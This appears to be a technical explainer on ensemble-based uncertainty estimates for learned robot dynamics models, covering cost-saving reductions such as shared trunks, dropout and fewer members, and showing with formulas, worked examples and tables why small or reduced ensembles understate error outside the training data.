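# Reduced ensembles for uncertainty in learned dynamics models, and why they understate it outside the training data

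## How an ensemble of learned models reports what it does not know

A dynamics model predicts the next state of a physical system from its present state and the action taken. A learned dynamics model, usually a neural network, is fitted to recorded data instead of derived from equations of motion. Controllers for robots and vehicles use such models to test actions before carrying them out. To judge how far to trust a prediction, engineers commonly train several models for the same task and measure how much their predictions differ. Controllers often don't have time to run many models, so in practice engineers use a reduced ensemble, which may be a few models, several models that share most of their layers, or a substitute that needs less computation. The uncertainty estimated by a reduced ensemble tends to be smaller than the real error, especially outside the training data.

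### A robot that predicts its own next step

In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained a dynamics model for ANYmal D, a four-legged walking robot. The state has 45 numbers: the linear and angular velocity of the body (six), the direction of gravity relative to the body (three), and the position, velocity and torque of each of the twelve joints (thirty-six). The action has twelve numbers, one target position for each joint. The robot runs at 50 time steps a second, so the model uses the last 32 steps to predict the state a fiftieth of a second later.

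A single prediction covers too little time to be of much use, so the model takes each output as its next input, producing a chain of predictions called a rollout. Li and colleagues train the robot's policy, the rule that picks its actions, inside rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds of predicted walking. An error early in a rollout affects every later prediction, and there are no measurements from the real robot to correct it.

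A prediction can be wrong for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the system, such as sensor noise or a foot landing on loose gravel, and it remains even with a perfect model. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. If the training data included no sideways trotting by ANYmal, many different predictions of that motion would fit the data, and recording it would narrow them down.

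The line between the two depends on what the model can observe. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability may fall on either side depending on the model and its inputs. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, conclude that a quantity a model cannot identify from its inputs behaves like noise, even if it could be learned from other inputs. None of ANYmal's 45 numbers describes the floor ahead. A model trained on a mixture of dry and wet floors would have to treat the difference as chance until a foot slipped, whereas adding a camera might make the difference learnable.

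### Splitting the variance

An ensemble is a set of dynamics models trained for the same task, and each model in it is a member. In the common design, member $m$ outputs two things for each predicted quantity, a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. Training minimises, over the recorded outcomes $y$,

$$\frac{\log \sigma_m^2}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu_m)^2}{2\sigma_m^2}.$$

A larger variance shrinks the second fraction and raises the first. The two effects balance when $\sigma_m^2$ equals the average squared error for similar inputs, so on inputs like those in the training data, each member's variance ends up close to the noise variance.

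Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, combine $M$ such members by treating them as equally likely and replacing the mixture with one bell curve of the same mean and variance. The mean is the plain average:

$$\bar\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m .$$

The variance comes apart into two pieces, which Sharma and Precup (2026), in *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure*, write out for a dynamics model:

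$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

The average of the members' predicted variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their predicted means estimates epistemic uncertainty. The spread, or disagreement, is the standard deviation of those means at one input.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, five ensemble members predict ANYmal's forward velocity in metres per second, once during an ordinary walk and once during a manoeuvre that rarely appears in the training data.

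| Member | Own variance, both cases | Predicted velocity, ordinary walk | Predicted velocity, rare manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0009 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.0010 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.0008 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.0009 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.0009 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

For the ordinary walk, the members' predictions average 0.51. The members' own variances, which represent noise, average 0.0009. Their predictions differ from 0.51 by −0.01, 0.01, −0.02, 0 and 0.02, and the squares of those differences average 0.0002. The total variance is therefore 0.0011, a standard deviation of 0.033, and most of the variance is noise. For the rare manoeuvre, the average prediction is 0.50 and the noise is the same, but the variance of the members' predictions rises to about 0.0063. The total variance is 0.0072, a standard deviation of 0.085, and 87% of the variance comes from differences between the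 members' predictions. The standard deviation of those predictions alone rises from 0.014 to 0.079.

This calculation does not use the true velocity. If the robot slowed to 0.2 during the manoeuvre, all five members were wrong by at least 0.21, but the spread would still be 0.079.

Implementations differ in ways that change the size of the result. Dividing by $M-1$ instead of $M$ makes the variance of five means a quarter larger. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sums the squared differences over all the predicted quantities to get one number per input. The published formula for ANYmal is a variance, but the released code computes a standard deviation. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, asked the ANYmal paper's first author about the discrepancy, who confirmed that the standard deviation was intended.

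### PETS and the move into control

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues worked on ordinary prediction tasks, with no robot and no actions. Probabilistic ensembles in learned control are usually traced to PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which Chua, Calandra and colleagues introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018). They note that the parts already existed and that the combination was new.

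PETS retrains five networks after every trial on all the data so far. At each time step, a planner proposes many sequences of actions. For each sequence, it makes twenty copies of the current state, called particles, and moves each one forward by sampling from one member's predicted distribution. The planner averages the reward over the particles, shifts its proposals towards the sequences that scored well, and repeats. The robot executes only the first action of the best sequence. In one variant, each particle keeps the same member throughout, so the variance split also applies to whole rollouts. Particles that share a member differ only through noise, while differences between the members' averages reflect what the data did not determine.

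On the half-cheetah, a simulated running figure, PETS needed about an eighth as much data as Soft Actor-Critic and 1/125 as much as Proximal Policy Optimization, both leading model-free methods. Chua and colleagues also compared four kinds of model. Ensembles whose members predict variances did best overall, followed by a single network that predicts a variance, then ensembles of point predictors, and last a single point predictor. The spread therefore accounted for only part of the gain. They judged the models mainly by the reward the controller earned, which does not measure whether the spread matched the error.

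Training determines the members' own variances only where there are data. Elsewhere they can take any value, and Chua and colleagues reported that they occasionally collapsed to zero or grew towards infinity. They therefore kept each variance between the lowest and highest values found on the training data. A member's own variance then cannot exceed that maximum, so any stronger signal of uncertainty about an unfamiliar input has to come from the spread of the members' predictions.

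### Where the differences come from

Five networks of the same design would come out identical if they started from the same weights and trained on the same data in the same order. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists the usual ways to make them differ. Random starting weights lead to different results because the training error has many local minima. Shuffling the data also changes the result because training proceeds in small batches. Resampling gives each member its own version of the dataset. PETS resamples by drawing $N$ items with replacement from a set of $N$. A given item is left out with probability $(1-1/N)^N$, about 37% for large $N$, so each member trains on about 63% of the distinct items.

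Resampling the training data can hurt an ensemble more than the added variety helps it. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that random starting weights and shuffling were sufficient, and that resampling made their results worse. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) measured how much the data and training randomness each contribute to the differences between models. They trained an ensemble on each of many reweighted versions of a dataset and separated the differences within ensembles from the differences between them. On average, the part due to the data was 11% as large as the part due to training randomness on CIFAR-10, a standard image set, 30% on the larger ImageNet, 37% on news articles and 66% on skin-lesion photographs.

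All four tasks are classification tasks, so the percentages may not carry over to a walking robot. The highest percentage comes from the smallest dataset, which has 900 training images, and robot data are often scarce too. The spread of an ensemble trained on a single dataset measures how much the prediction depends on randomness in training. It doesn't measure how the prediction would have changed if different walks had been recorded, or any error caused by the design that all members share. The theory of Jain and Bates assumes that the model can represent the truth, so it doesn't cover errors caused by the shared design.

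### The assumption under test

The argument for using spread to measure uncertainty is that training pulls every member to the same answer where recorded steps are plentiful, whatever its starting weights. Where steps are sparse, the data barely constrains their predictions, so each member extrapolates differently. Chua and colleagues illustrate this with 2,000 noisy points from a sine curve, drawn from two intervals separated by a gap. The members agree near the points and tend to diverge far from them. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the expectation more strongly, saying that the members converge to identical predictions within the data and disagree outside it.

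Controllers use this relation in reverse, taking agreement among members as a sign that the model is right. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, make that inference conditional on each member being able to represent the true dynamics, as does *Biased Dreams* (2026). Khan and Šiljak point to another assumption, usually unstated, that whatever is new in the world also looks new in the model's input.

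The phrase "out of distribution" covers both unfamiliar inputs and familiar inputs that now lead to different outcomes. When ANYmal trots sideways for the first time, its inputs are unlike the training data, and the ensemble members might disagree because they had little data for that motion. When ANYmal steps onto ice, its joint readings can be ordinary at that moment even though the rule linking them to the next state has changed, so at first the input contains nothing unfamiliar to make the members disagree.

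Controllers and learning algorithms use the spread in four main ways. The first is to penalise reward. MOPO, which Li and colleagues adapt for ANYmal, replaces the predicted reward $r$ with $r-\lambda u$, where $u$ is the uncertainty and $\lambda$ is a weight the engineer chooses. The second is to cut off the rollout. The method of Frauenknecht and colleagues ends an imagined trajectory once the members' disagreement passes a threshold, while MOReL, an earlier method, sends the trajectory into a heavily penalised state. The third is to encourage exploration. Plan2Explore adds a bonus for reaching places where the members differ, so that the robot collects data there. The fourth is to improve safety, which the spread can do by setting an extra distance to keep from an obstacle or limit, or by triggering a veto. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*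 (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a veto that counts excessive disagreement as a failure in its own right and overrides the proposed action with a fallback.

### Ranking errors and sizing them

These uses require different things of the spread. Singh, who rebuilt the ANYmal model and tested its uncertainty, distinguishes ranking from sizing. Ranking is good when larger spread goes with larger error, whatever the size of either. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match exactly and near 0 when they are unrelated. Sizing is good when the spread is as large as the error it is meant to predict. Coverage measures this as the fraction of true outcomes that fall inside the stated interval. If errors follow a bell curve and the stated standard deviation is correct, one standard deviation either side of the prediction covers 68% of outcomes and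 two cover 95%.

For the ordinary walk in the table, the interval within one standard deviation of the mean runs from about 0.48 to 0.54 metres per second. Over many such predictions, roughly two in three true velocities should fall inside their intervals. Dividing every stated standard deviation by ten would not change the ranking of predictions by uncertainty, but it would reduce coverage to about 8%.

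An exploration bonus needs little more than the ranking, and so does a stop or a veto if someone can set the threshold from data. Seo and colleagues set theirs so that a chosen share of familiar transitions falls below it. A reward penalty still works if the size is wrong by a constant factor, because adjusting the weight $\lambda$ can correct it, but no single weight can correct a factor that changes along the rollout. A safety margin in metres depends directly on the size.

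In the released ANYmal model, the ensemble's spread was larger where errors were larger, but it greatly understated their size. Over 100-step rollouts, Singh measured a rank correlation of 0.90 between spread and error, but an interval of one standard deviation, computed from the spread, covered 4.6% of outcomes instead of the expected 68%. The test used one robot, one gait and twenty separate stretches of walking, possibly including training data, so the exact figures apply only to that model.

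Ensemble disagreement does not always rank errors well either. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) examined five predictors that work on image features instead of joint readings. The correlation between their disagreement and their errors was 0.678 in situations like those of the training task, but 0.027 under random actions, which is too close to zero to establish a relation.

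## Ways to make an ensemble cheaper to run

Before each action, a planner like the one in PETS predicts the outcome of many candidate action sequences, and an ensemble multiplies that work by the number of members. Engineers reduce the resources an ensemble needs by running fewer members, sharing layers among them, making several versions of one trained network, or measuring uncertainty with a different model. These methods save different resources, and each removes a different source of disagreement among members.

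### The cost of one control cycle

If a planner runs every member on every candidate plan, the number of model evaluations in each control cycle is

$$\text{plans}\times\text{prediction steps}\times\text{members}.$$

Scoring 1,000 plans of 30 steps each with a 5-member ensemble takes 150,000 model evaluations. A robot that updates its action 50 times a second therefore needs 7.5 million evaluations a second. Revising the plans over five rounds per update would raise this to 37.5 million.

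Judging by the layer sizes of the ANYmal model that Li and colleagues trained, a single member that shares no layers would have about 680,000 weights. Each evaluation uses every weight for roughly one multiplication and one addition, so 7.5 million evaluations a second require about 10 trillion operations a second. A high-end graphics card can run that many, but the ordinary processor in a small robot can't.

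An ensemble of five models this size needs little memory, about 14 megabytes at four bytes per weight. With large models, memory can limit how many members are practical. The networks that Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) use in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* include FastWAM, which has 6 billion weights and predicts future camera images together with the robot's actions. At two bytes per weight, one copy takes up 12 gigabytes and five take up 60.

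Latency, the time until a result is ready, depends on which calculations must wait for others. The 30 prediction steps must run in order because each one starts from the previous output, so a 20-millisecond cycle leaves 0.67 milliseconds per step. Within a step, all 5,000 evaluations (1,000 plans for each of five members) can run at the same time. Seo and colleagues, for example, evaluate all their ensemble members in batched matrix multiplications. On a graphics card with spare capacity, removing members therefore saves arithmetic and energy but little time. On a processor that is already fully used, five members take about five times as long as one.

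Some controllers have no such deadline because they use the model only during training. Li and colleagues train their policy on 4,096 parallel model rollouts of 100 steps each, for up to 2,500 iterations, which is up to about a billion predicted steps. The finished policy runs on ANYmal without the model. An ensemble that needs less compute would shorten the training but wouldn't change the robot's reaction time.

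### Running fewer members

Reducing an ensemble from five members to two cuts the evaluations per cycle from 150,000 to 60,000 and memory by the same proportion. But a spread computed from two predictions is less reliable than one computed from five, and it leaves out any way of extrapolating that only the discarded members had learned.

Römer and colleagues measured both computing time and accuracy on a real robot arm. Their networks are policies, which output actions instead of predicted states, and the researchers use disagreement between copies of a policy to detect that an attempt is failing. The arm placed a bowl on a plate, stacked bowls, and put a toy brick in a drawer, with unfamiliar objects in the background. They scored detection by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures detected and the share of successes left alone. Guessing gives 50%. Four copies reached 78%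 and added 251 milliseconds to each action prediction, while two reached 73% and added 89 milliseconds. The policy alone took about 170 milliseconds, and each extra copy added about 85.

Training several such policies from scratch would have taken too much compute, so Römer and colleagues fine-tuned one pre-trained policy several times on the same data, in a different order each time. The copies can differ in what they learned during fine-tuning, but they all start with any errors the original policy had.

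Engineers also train more members than they run and keep the best. For example, MOPO trains seven networks and keeps the five with the lowest error on validation data (recorded transitions held out of training). Running five networks instead of seven takes two-sevenths less computation, but all seven must still be trained. Choosing members by low error also favors ones that make similar predictions on familiar data. If two members have root-mean-square errors $e_i$ and $e_j$ on the validation data, the root-mean-square difference between their predictions there is at most $e_i+e_j$, so keeping the members with the smallest errors lowers this limit.

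Validation error does not directly measure how well a member extrapolates. In the invented ANYmal example, suppose the true velocity during the ordinary walk was 0.51 metres per second and an engineer keeps the three members that came closest. Dropping members 3 and 5 reduces the spread for the ordinary walk from 0.014 to 0.008. For the rare manoeuvre, it leaves predictions of 0.50, 0.62 and 0.55 and reduces the spread from 0.079 to 0.049. The discarded members had predicted 0.41 and 0.42. If the robot actually slowed to 0.2, those two were the closest, and dropping them raises the error of the average from 0.30 to 0.36. With other numbers, the selection could just as well have kept the members that extrapolate best.

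A planner can instead keep all five members and run only one of them on each simulated trajectory. The evaluations per cycle drop to 30,000, while memory stays the same. The planner then gets only one prediction for each input, so it can't compute the spread at a single step. If each plan has only one trajectory, a plan may also score well merely because its member predicts high rewards. The twenty particles per plan in PETS avoid this, but with 1,000 plans they take 600,000 evaluations per cycle, four times as many as running each member once per plan.

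### Sharing most of the layers

The early layers of a network turn the raw input into features, and the last layers turn those features into a prediction. Members can share the early layers, called the trunk, and have a small output head each. If the trunk accounts for a fraction $s$ of one model's arithmetic, then $M$ heads on a shared trunk cost $s+M(1-s)$ model evaluations instead of $M$. The saving in arithmetic is a factor of

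$$\frac{M}{s+M(1-s)},$$

which can never exceed the number of members.

The ANYmal model has this design. Li and colleagues call it RWM-O in one version of their paper and RWM-U in a later one. Its trunk is a recurrent network with two layers of 256 units, and it carries a summary of earlier steps forward. Each of the five heads has a hidden layer of 128 units and predicts the mean and variance of the next state. These sizes give about 640,000 weights in the trunk and about 45,000 in each head, so $s$ is about 0.93 and the model needs about a quarter of the arithmetic of five complete networks.

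That saving depends on all five heads sharing the same input at each step. Li and colleagues average the heads' predictions and use the average as the next input, so the trunk runs once per step. If each head followed its own trajectory, the inputs would differ after the first step and the trunk would have to run five times per step, which would cancel almost all of the saving. But averaging also keeps the members from diverging over the rollout as five separate trajectories could, so the spread at each step reflects only how the heads differ at one shared input.

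*HumanoidNDM* (2026) describes a model with even simpler heads for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The robot learns between attempts, with about 10 seconds of data collection and 3 seconds to update the dynamics model and the policy in each round, so training has to be fast. A transformer and three more layers, all shared, turn the last ten steps into 512 features. Each of the five heads is a single linear map from those features to a change in the state, trained on a different random subset of the data. *HumanoidNDM* calls the saving significant but gives no figure. The layer sizes imply about 350,000 weights in the shared part and about 33,000 in each head.

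In both robots' models, the heads share the trunk's features and can differ only in how they predict the next state from them. If the trunk produces the same features for an unfamiliar input as for a familiar one, each head makes the same prediction for both, so the spread is also the same.

A sub-ensemble also avoids most of the training that a full ensemble needs. *Deep Sub-Ensembles for Fast Uncertainty Estimation in Image Classification* (2019) describes training one complete network, freezing its trunk, and then training additional heads on the full dataset. The extra heads don't influence the features, because the trunk learned them with only the original head. In the ANYmal model, however, all five heads contribute to the loss that trains the trunk.

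Valdenegro-Toro (2023), in *Sub-Ensembles for Fast Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, measured the speed-up on image classification. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-20 network, sub-ensembles ran 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast as full ensembles, with a small increase in error. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, a different network gave speed-ups of up to 5 to 15 times. A sub-ensemble can cut arithmetic fifteenfold only if it has at least fifteen members, so a five-member dynamics model can't match that saving.

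Members can also share layers without having a common trunk. *Layer Ensembles* (Oleksiienko and Iosifidis, 2022) trains several versions of each layer and forms a member by choosing one version at every level. Three versions of each of four layers would give 81 members from twelve trained layers. Members that begin with the same layers can share those calculations, which made the method up to 19 times faster. Ranking the combinations and running fewer of them gave better uncertainty estimates than a full ensemble, so discarding members doesn't always make the estimate worse. Members that share their early layers still compute the same features there, so their predictions can differ only because of later layers.

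### Making several members from one network

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units in a network. Engineers normally use it only during training, but if they leave it on afterwards, each random pattern gives a different version of the network.

Syntakas and Vlachos (2024), in *Dropout MPC*, built a controller for a wheeled robot that uses dropout to create an ensemble from a single dynamics model. The model is a network with one hidden layer of 30 units, small enough to run on an ordinary desktop processor. At each time step, the controller makes ten versions of the network, switching off each unit with a probability of 20%. It plans separately with each version and with the complete network. The final action is a weighted average of the action planned with the complete network (weight 0.7) and the mean of the other ten (weight 0.3).

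This method trains and stores one network instead of ten, but solving its eleven planning problems takes about as much computation at run time as an ordinary ensemble does. In simulated navigation and parallel parking, the robot performed about as well as it did with the complete network alone. The advantage over using that network alone was an estimate of uncertainty, which Syntakas and Vlachos did not compare with the actual prediction errors.

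With a dropout rate of 20%, any two versions of the network share on average 19 of the 30 hidden units, with identical weights. Their disagreement shows how much the prediction depends on particular units of one trained network, and its size depends partly on the dropout rate the engineer chose. It can't show what a separately trained network would have predicted.

BatchEnsemble gives each member a few trained weights of its own. In the form that *probly* (2026) uses, the weights of member $m$ are

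$$W_m = W\circ(r_m s_m^{\mathsf T}),$$

where $W$ is a weight matrix that all members share, $r_m$ and $s_m$ are two lists of numbers specific to the member, and $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, the shared matrix has 65,536 weights and each member adds only 512. Five members need 68,096 numbers instead of 327,680.

Sharing $W$ saves much less computation than memory. Applying $W_m$ to an input means scaling the input by $s_m$, multiplying it by $W$, and scaling the result by $r_m$, so every member still needs its own multiplication by $W$. The main gain at run time comes from loading one large matrix instead of five. Members can strengthen or weaken the shared connections in a pattern set by $r_m$ and $s_m$, but they can't learn unrelated sets of weights. How much they differ at the start is also adjustable. *probly* draws the initial scaling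 factors around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for ImageNet.

Adding random noise to a trained network's weights requires no further training. In the robot-arm tests, Römer and colleagues replaced the second trained copy of the policy with a noisy version of the first. They did this at the settings that required the least computation, which compare a single sampled action at a single point in the process that generates it. Two trained copies reached 70% accuracy and added 32 milliseconds, while using the noisy copy gave 68% and added 29 milliseconds, so almost all of the saving was in training. Adding noise measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes around one set of weights, but it misses solutions further away.

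Römer and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy from these reductions as slight, which is fair for the steps that start from two copies, where accuracy fell from 73% to 68%. The full set of reductions, starting from four copies, cut the added time by almost nine-tenths, but it also cut the advantage over guessing by more than a third, from 28 percentage points to 18.

One network can also contain several subnetworks. Gillis and Trappenberg include one such design, MIMO (multi-input, multi-output). During training, the network takes several different examples at once and predicts an outcome for each, which encourages it to develop partly separate paths. At run time, it takes the same input several times and returns several predictions in one pass, using close to the computation of a single model. The subnetworks split a fixed number of units, so they can't capture disagreement between solutions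 that would each need most of the network.

### A separate ensemble beside a large model

In UNISafe, Seo and colleagues control a robot arm with a world model, a dynamics model that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how those numbers change. They train the world model once, freeze it, and use it to make the predictions. They then train five other networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action, and use these networks only to estimate uncertainty.

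Seo and colleagues give several reasons for not making an ensemble of the world model itself. A world model learns the latent state and the predictions together, so the ensemble members would have to learn from changing targets. It also learns by matching probability distributions, whereas standard ensemble training fits each member directly to observed outcomes. Other researchers address this by training one randomly chosen member at a time, but Seo and colleagues found that this gave weaker latent states and less reliable uncertainty. They also needed a measure of the system's randomness to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and found that the world model's own variance was a poor one. Finally, they argue that world models are becoming too large to copy.

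Computing the latent state and its uncertainty took less than 0.1 seconds on a desktop computer, and the ensemble used 2 to 4 gigabytes of graphics memory. A tenth of a second is five control cycles at 50 Hz, so this upper limit doesn't establish that the method could run in ANYmal's control loop. The separate networks are also fairly large compared with ordinary dynamics models. The latent state has 1,536 numbers, and the published layer sizes imply roughly 30 million weights in each network.

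To save time, Seo and colleagues compare the $K$ members with a formula that needs no random sampling:

$$u=-\log\Big[\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j}D_{ij}\Big]+\frac{1}{K}\sum_i\log D_{ii}.$$

Here $D_{ij}$ measures how much the distributions predicted by members $i$ and $j$ overlap. If all the predictions coincide, $u$ is zero. If the members have equal variances and their predictions are far apart, only the $D_{ii}$ terms remain and $u$ levels off at $\log K$, about 1.6 for five members. This is acceptable for a veto with a threshold, but $u$ can't be used as an estimate of the size of an error.

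All five networks use latent states from the same frozen encoder, so their disagreement can't reflect uncertainty about how to encode an image. It also reflects gaps in what these networks have learned, which may differ from the world model's gaps. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a separate ensemble may not capture the world model's true uncertainty.

### Using one model instead of an ensemble

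A density network works like a single member of a probabilistic ensemble, and a controller can use the network's predicted variance alone as the measure of uncertainty. In *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024) argue that a single well-calibrated model of this type can do better than an ensemble. Their model predicts the next state one part at a time, with a separate network for each part. Each network also takes the parts already predicted as input, so the model can capture relations between parts.

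One test compared a single model with an ensemble on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by training policies inside each learned model with a penalty for uncertainty. An untrained policy scores 0, and one trained fully in the real simulator scores 100. On three datasets, policies trained in the single model scored 67, 71 and 64, compared with 14, 29 and 32 for those trained in the ensemble. On a fourth dataset, recorded from random actions, both scored about 32. Each score averages only three runs, which sometimes varied widely, and all the results come from one simulated robot.

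On held-out data, the ensemble overstated its one-step errors. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that each member's own variance already matched its error, so adding the spread made the total too large. Singh found that the ANYmal ensemble understated its errors, but the findings don't conflict because Singh used the spread alone and rollouts of 100 steps. The Hopper test data came from the same recordings as the training data, so the Hopper result doesn't extend to unfamiliar inputs.

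Over longer predictions, the single model was less accurate than the ensemble on two datasets and more accurate on the other two. After ten steps on the random-action dataset, it explained 50% of the variation in the true outcomes, compared with 94% for the ensemble.

A single density network can still be slow. Predicting ANYmal's 45 state variables one at a time for 30 steps would take 1,350 sequential evaluations, which leaves about 15 microseconds for each in a 20-millisecond cycle. A density network also provides no measure of disagreement, because it makes only one prediction. Outside the training data, its variance is as arbitrary as that of any ensemble member.

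Distance-aware models measure how far an input lies from the training data, usually by comparing features inside the network. Gillis and Trappenberg rate several of these models, which need only one evaluation, among the best methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs in classification. Seo and colleagues tried a related method on a simulated car, replacing their ensemble with a model of how common each combination of latent state and action was in the training data. It classified states as safe or unsafe with a balanced accuracy of 92%, compared with 94% for the ensemble, but a version that used the latent state without the action reached only 77%.

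An input's distance from the training data shows that the input is unusual, but not whether all plausible models would predict nearly the same outcome for it or widely different ones. The distance also isn't in metres or metres per second, so a controller can't use it as a safety margin without first relating it to measured errors.

Distillation trains one network to reproduce the average and spread of an existing ensemble's predictions. The engineer still has to train every member, but only the distilled network runs on the robot. This network learns the spread only at the inputs where the engineer ran the ensemble. At any other input it extrapolates the spread, and it can miss a disagreement that the original members would have shown.

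### Savings and losses compared

Gillis and Trappenberg find, mainly from classification results, that ensembles whose members differ throughout the network give the strongest uncertainty estimates. These ensembles also require the most computation. The table compares each reduction with an ensemble of complete, separately trained members.

| Reduction | Saving and measured effect | Disagreement it can't express |
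|---|---|---|
| Fewer members | Arithmetic, memory and training; from four policies to two, added time fell from 251 to 89 ms and accuracy from 78% to 73% | Predictions of the missing members |
| Best members by validation error | Running cost only | Extrapolations of members that were slightly worse on familiar data |
| One member per trajectory | Four-fifths of the arithmetic with five members | Differences at a single input |
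| Shared trunk | About three-quarters of the arithmetic for ANYmal; sub-ensembles 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast on CIFAR-10, with slightly more error | Different features |
| Interchangeable layers | Up to 19 times as fast | Different features wherever members share early layers |
| Dropout | Training and memory; control about as good as with one network | Separately trained solutions |
| BatchEnsemble | About four-fifths of the memory with five members | Unrelated sets of weights |
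| Weight noise | Training of a second copy; accuracy 68% instead of 70% | Solutions far from the trained weights |
| Subnetworks | Nearly all the cost of extra members | Solutions that need most of the network |
| Separate ensemble | Copies of the world model; under 0.1 s and 2 to 4 GB | Different readings of an image |
| Density network | Extra members; higher scores on three of four Hopper datasets | All disagreement |
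| Distance-aware model | Extra members; 92% accuracy instead of 94% for a related density model | Different possible outcomes |
| Distilled model | Running cost only | Disagreement at inputs not used for distillation |

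## What is lost by keeping only a few members

If ensemble members are independent draws from the models that training could have produced, an engineer can use probability theory to calculate how much less reliable their spread becomes with only a few members. But real members also share some errors, and adding more members does not make the spread reflect them. Whether five members are enough therefore depends on how much of their error is shared.

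### A small sample of plausible models

If an engineer retrained the ANYmal model with new random starting weights, it would predict a slightly different velocity for the same input. Thousands of repeats would give a distribution of predictions, and an ensemble of $M$ members is a sample of $M$ from it. Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, judge an ensemble by assuming that the true outcome behaves like one more draw from that distribution. This assumption favours the ensemble because it rules out any mistake that every training run makes.

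Put the $M$ predictions and the new draw in order of size. The new draw is equally likely to take any of the $M+1$ places, so it comes lowest with probability $1/(M+1)$ and highest with the same probability. The chance that it falls outside the range of the members is

$$\frac{2}{M+1},$$

whatever the shape of the distribution. That is 67% for two members, 33% for five and 18% for ten. An engineer would need 39 members for their range to contain 95% of new draws.

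Small samples are especially likely to leave out unusual models. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the computation needed for training usually limits ensembles to five to ten members, which systematically undersamples the less likely possibilities. Suppose one training run in ten produces a model that predicts a fall. An ensemble of $M$ members contains no such model with probability $0.9^M$, which is 81% for two members, 59% for five and 35% for ten.

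The spread also varies from one sample of members to another. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of predictions across infinitely many members, and let $d$ be the standard deviation across $M$ members, calculated with the divisor $M-1$. If the predictions are normally distributed, $(M-1)d^2/\tau^2$ has a chi-square distribution with $M-1$ degrees of freedom. The measured spread $d$ is less than half of $\tau$ when this quantity is below $(M-1)/4$, which happens 38% of the time with two members, 22% with three and 9% with five.

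The five invented predictions for ANYmal's rare manoeuvre are 0.50, 0.62, 0.41, 0.55 and 0.42 metres per second, and their spread is 0.089 with the divisor $M-1$. An engineer who kept only two members could have chosen any of ten pairs. With the same input and training data, members 3 and 5 have a spread of 0.007, while members 2 and 3 have a spread of 0.148, about twenty times as large.

This variation affects how inputs rank by estimated spread, as well as the size of the estimates. If one input has twice the true spread of another, and the members' deviations at the two inputs are unrelated, an ensemble of two ranks the inputs in the wrong order 30% of the time and an ensemble of five 10%.

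| | 2 members | 3 members | 5 members | 10 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New draw falls outside the members' range | 67% | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| Spread is under half its true value | 38% | 22% | 9% | 1% |
| Two inputs ranked wrongly, true spreads differing by a factor of two | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| New draws within two spreads of the average | 65% | 77% | 86% | 91% |
| Multiplier on the spread for a 95% interval | 15.6 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

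All but the first row assume Gaussian draws. The last row comes from a standard result that Beachy, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Epistemic Modeling Uncertainty of Rapid Neural Network Ensembles for Adaptive Learning*, applied to networks for aircraft design. The 95% interval for a new draw is

$$\bar\mu \pm t_{M-1}\,d\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{M}} .$$

The square root allows for the average of a few members lying away from the centre of the distribution. The factor $t_{M-1}$ allows for the spread coming out too small by chance. The range $\pm t_{M-1}$ encloses the central 95% of Student's t-distribution with $M-1$ degrees of freedom, and $t_{M-1}$ falls from 12.7 for two members to 2.8 for five. As the number of members grows, the whole multiplier approaches 1.96, the Gaussian value.

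With two members, the t-distribution is a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance. With three, the variance is infinite. Beachy and colleagues therefore recommend always using more than three members.

For ANYmal's rare manoeuvre, the five-member interval runs from 0.23 to 0.77 metres per second, which still excludes the invented true velocity of 0.2. With only members 1 and 4, the interval would run from about 0 to 1.1, too wide to be much use to a controller, and with only members 3 and 5, it would run from 0.30 to 0.53. Multiplying the spread of two members by 15.6 gives the right coverage on average, but it makes most intervals very wide to compensate for inputs where the two members agree by chance.

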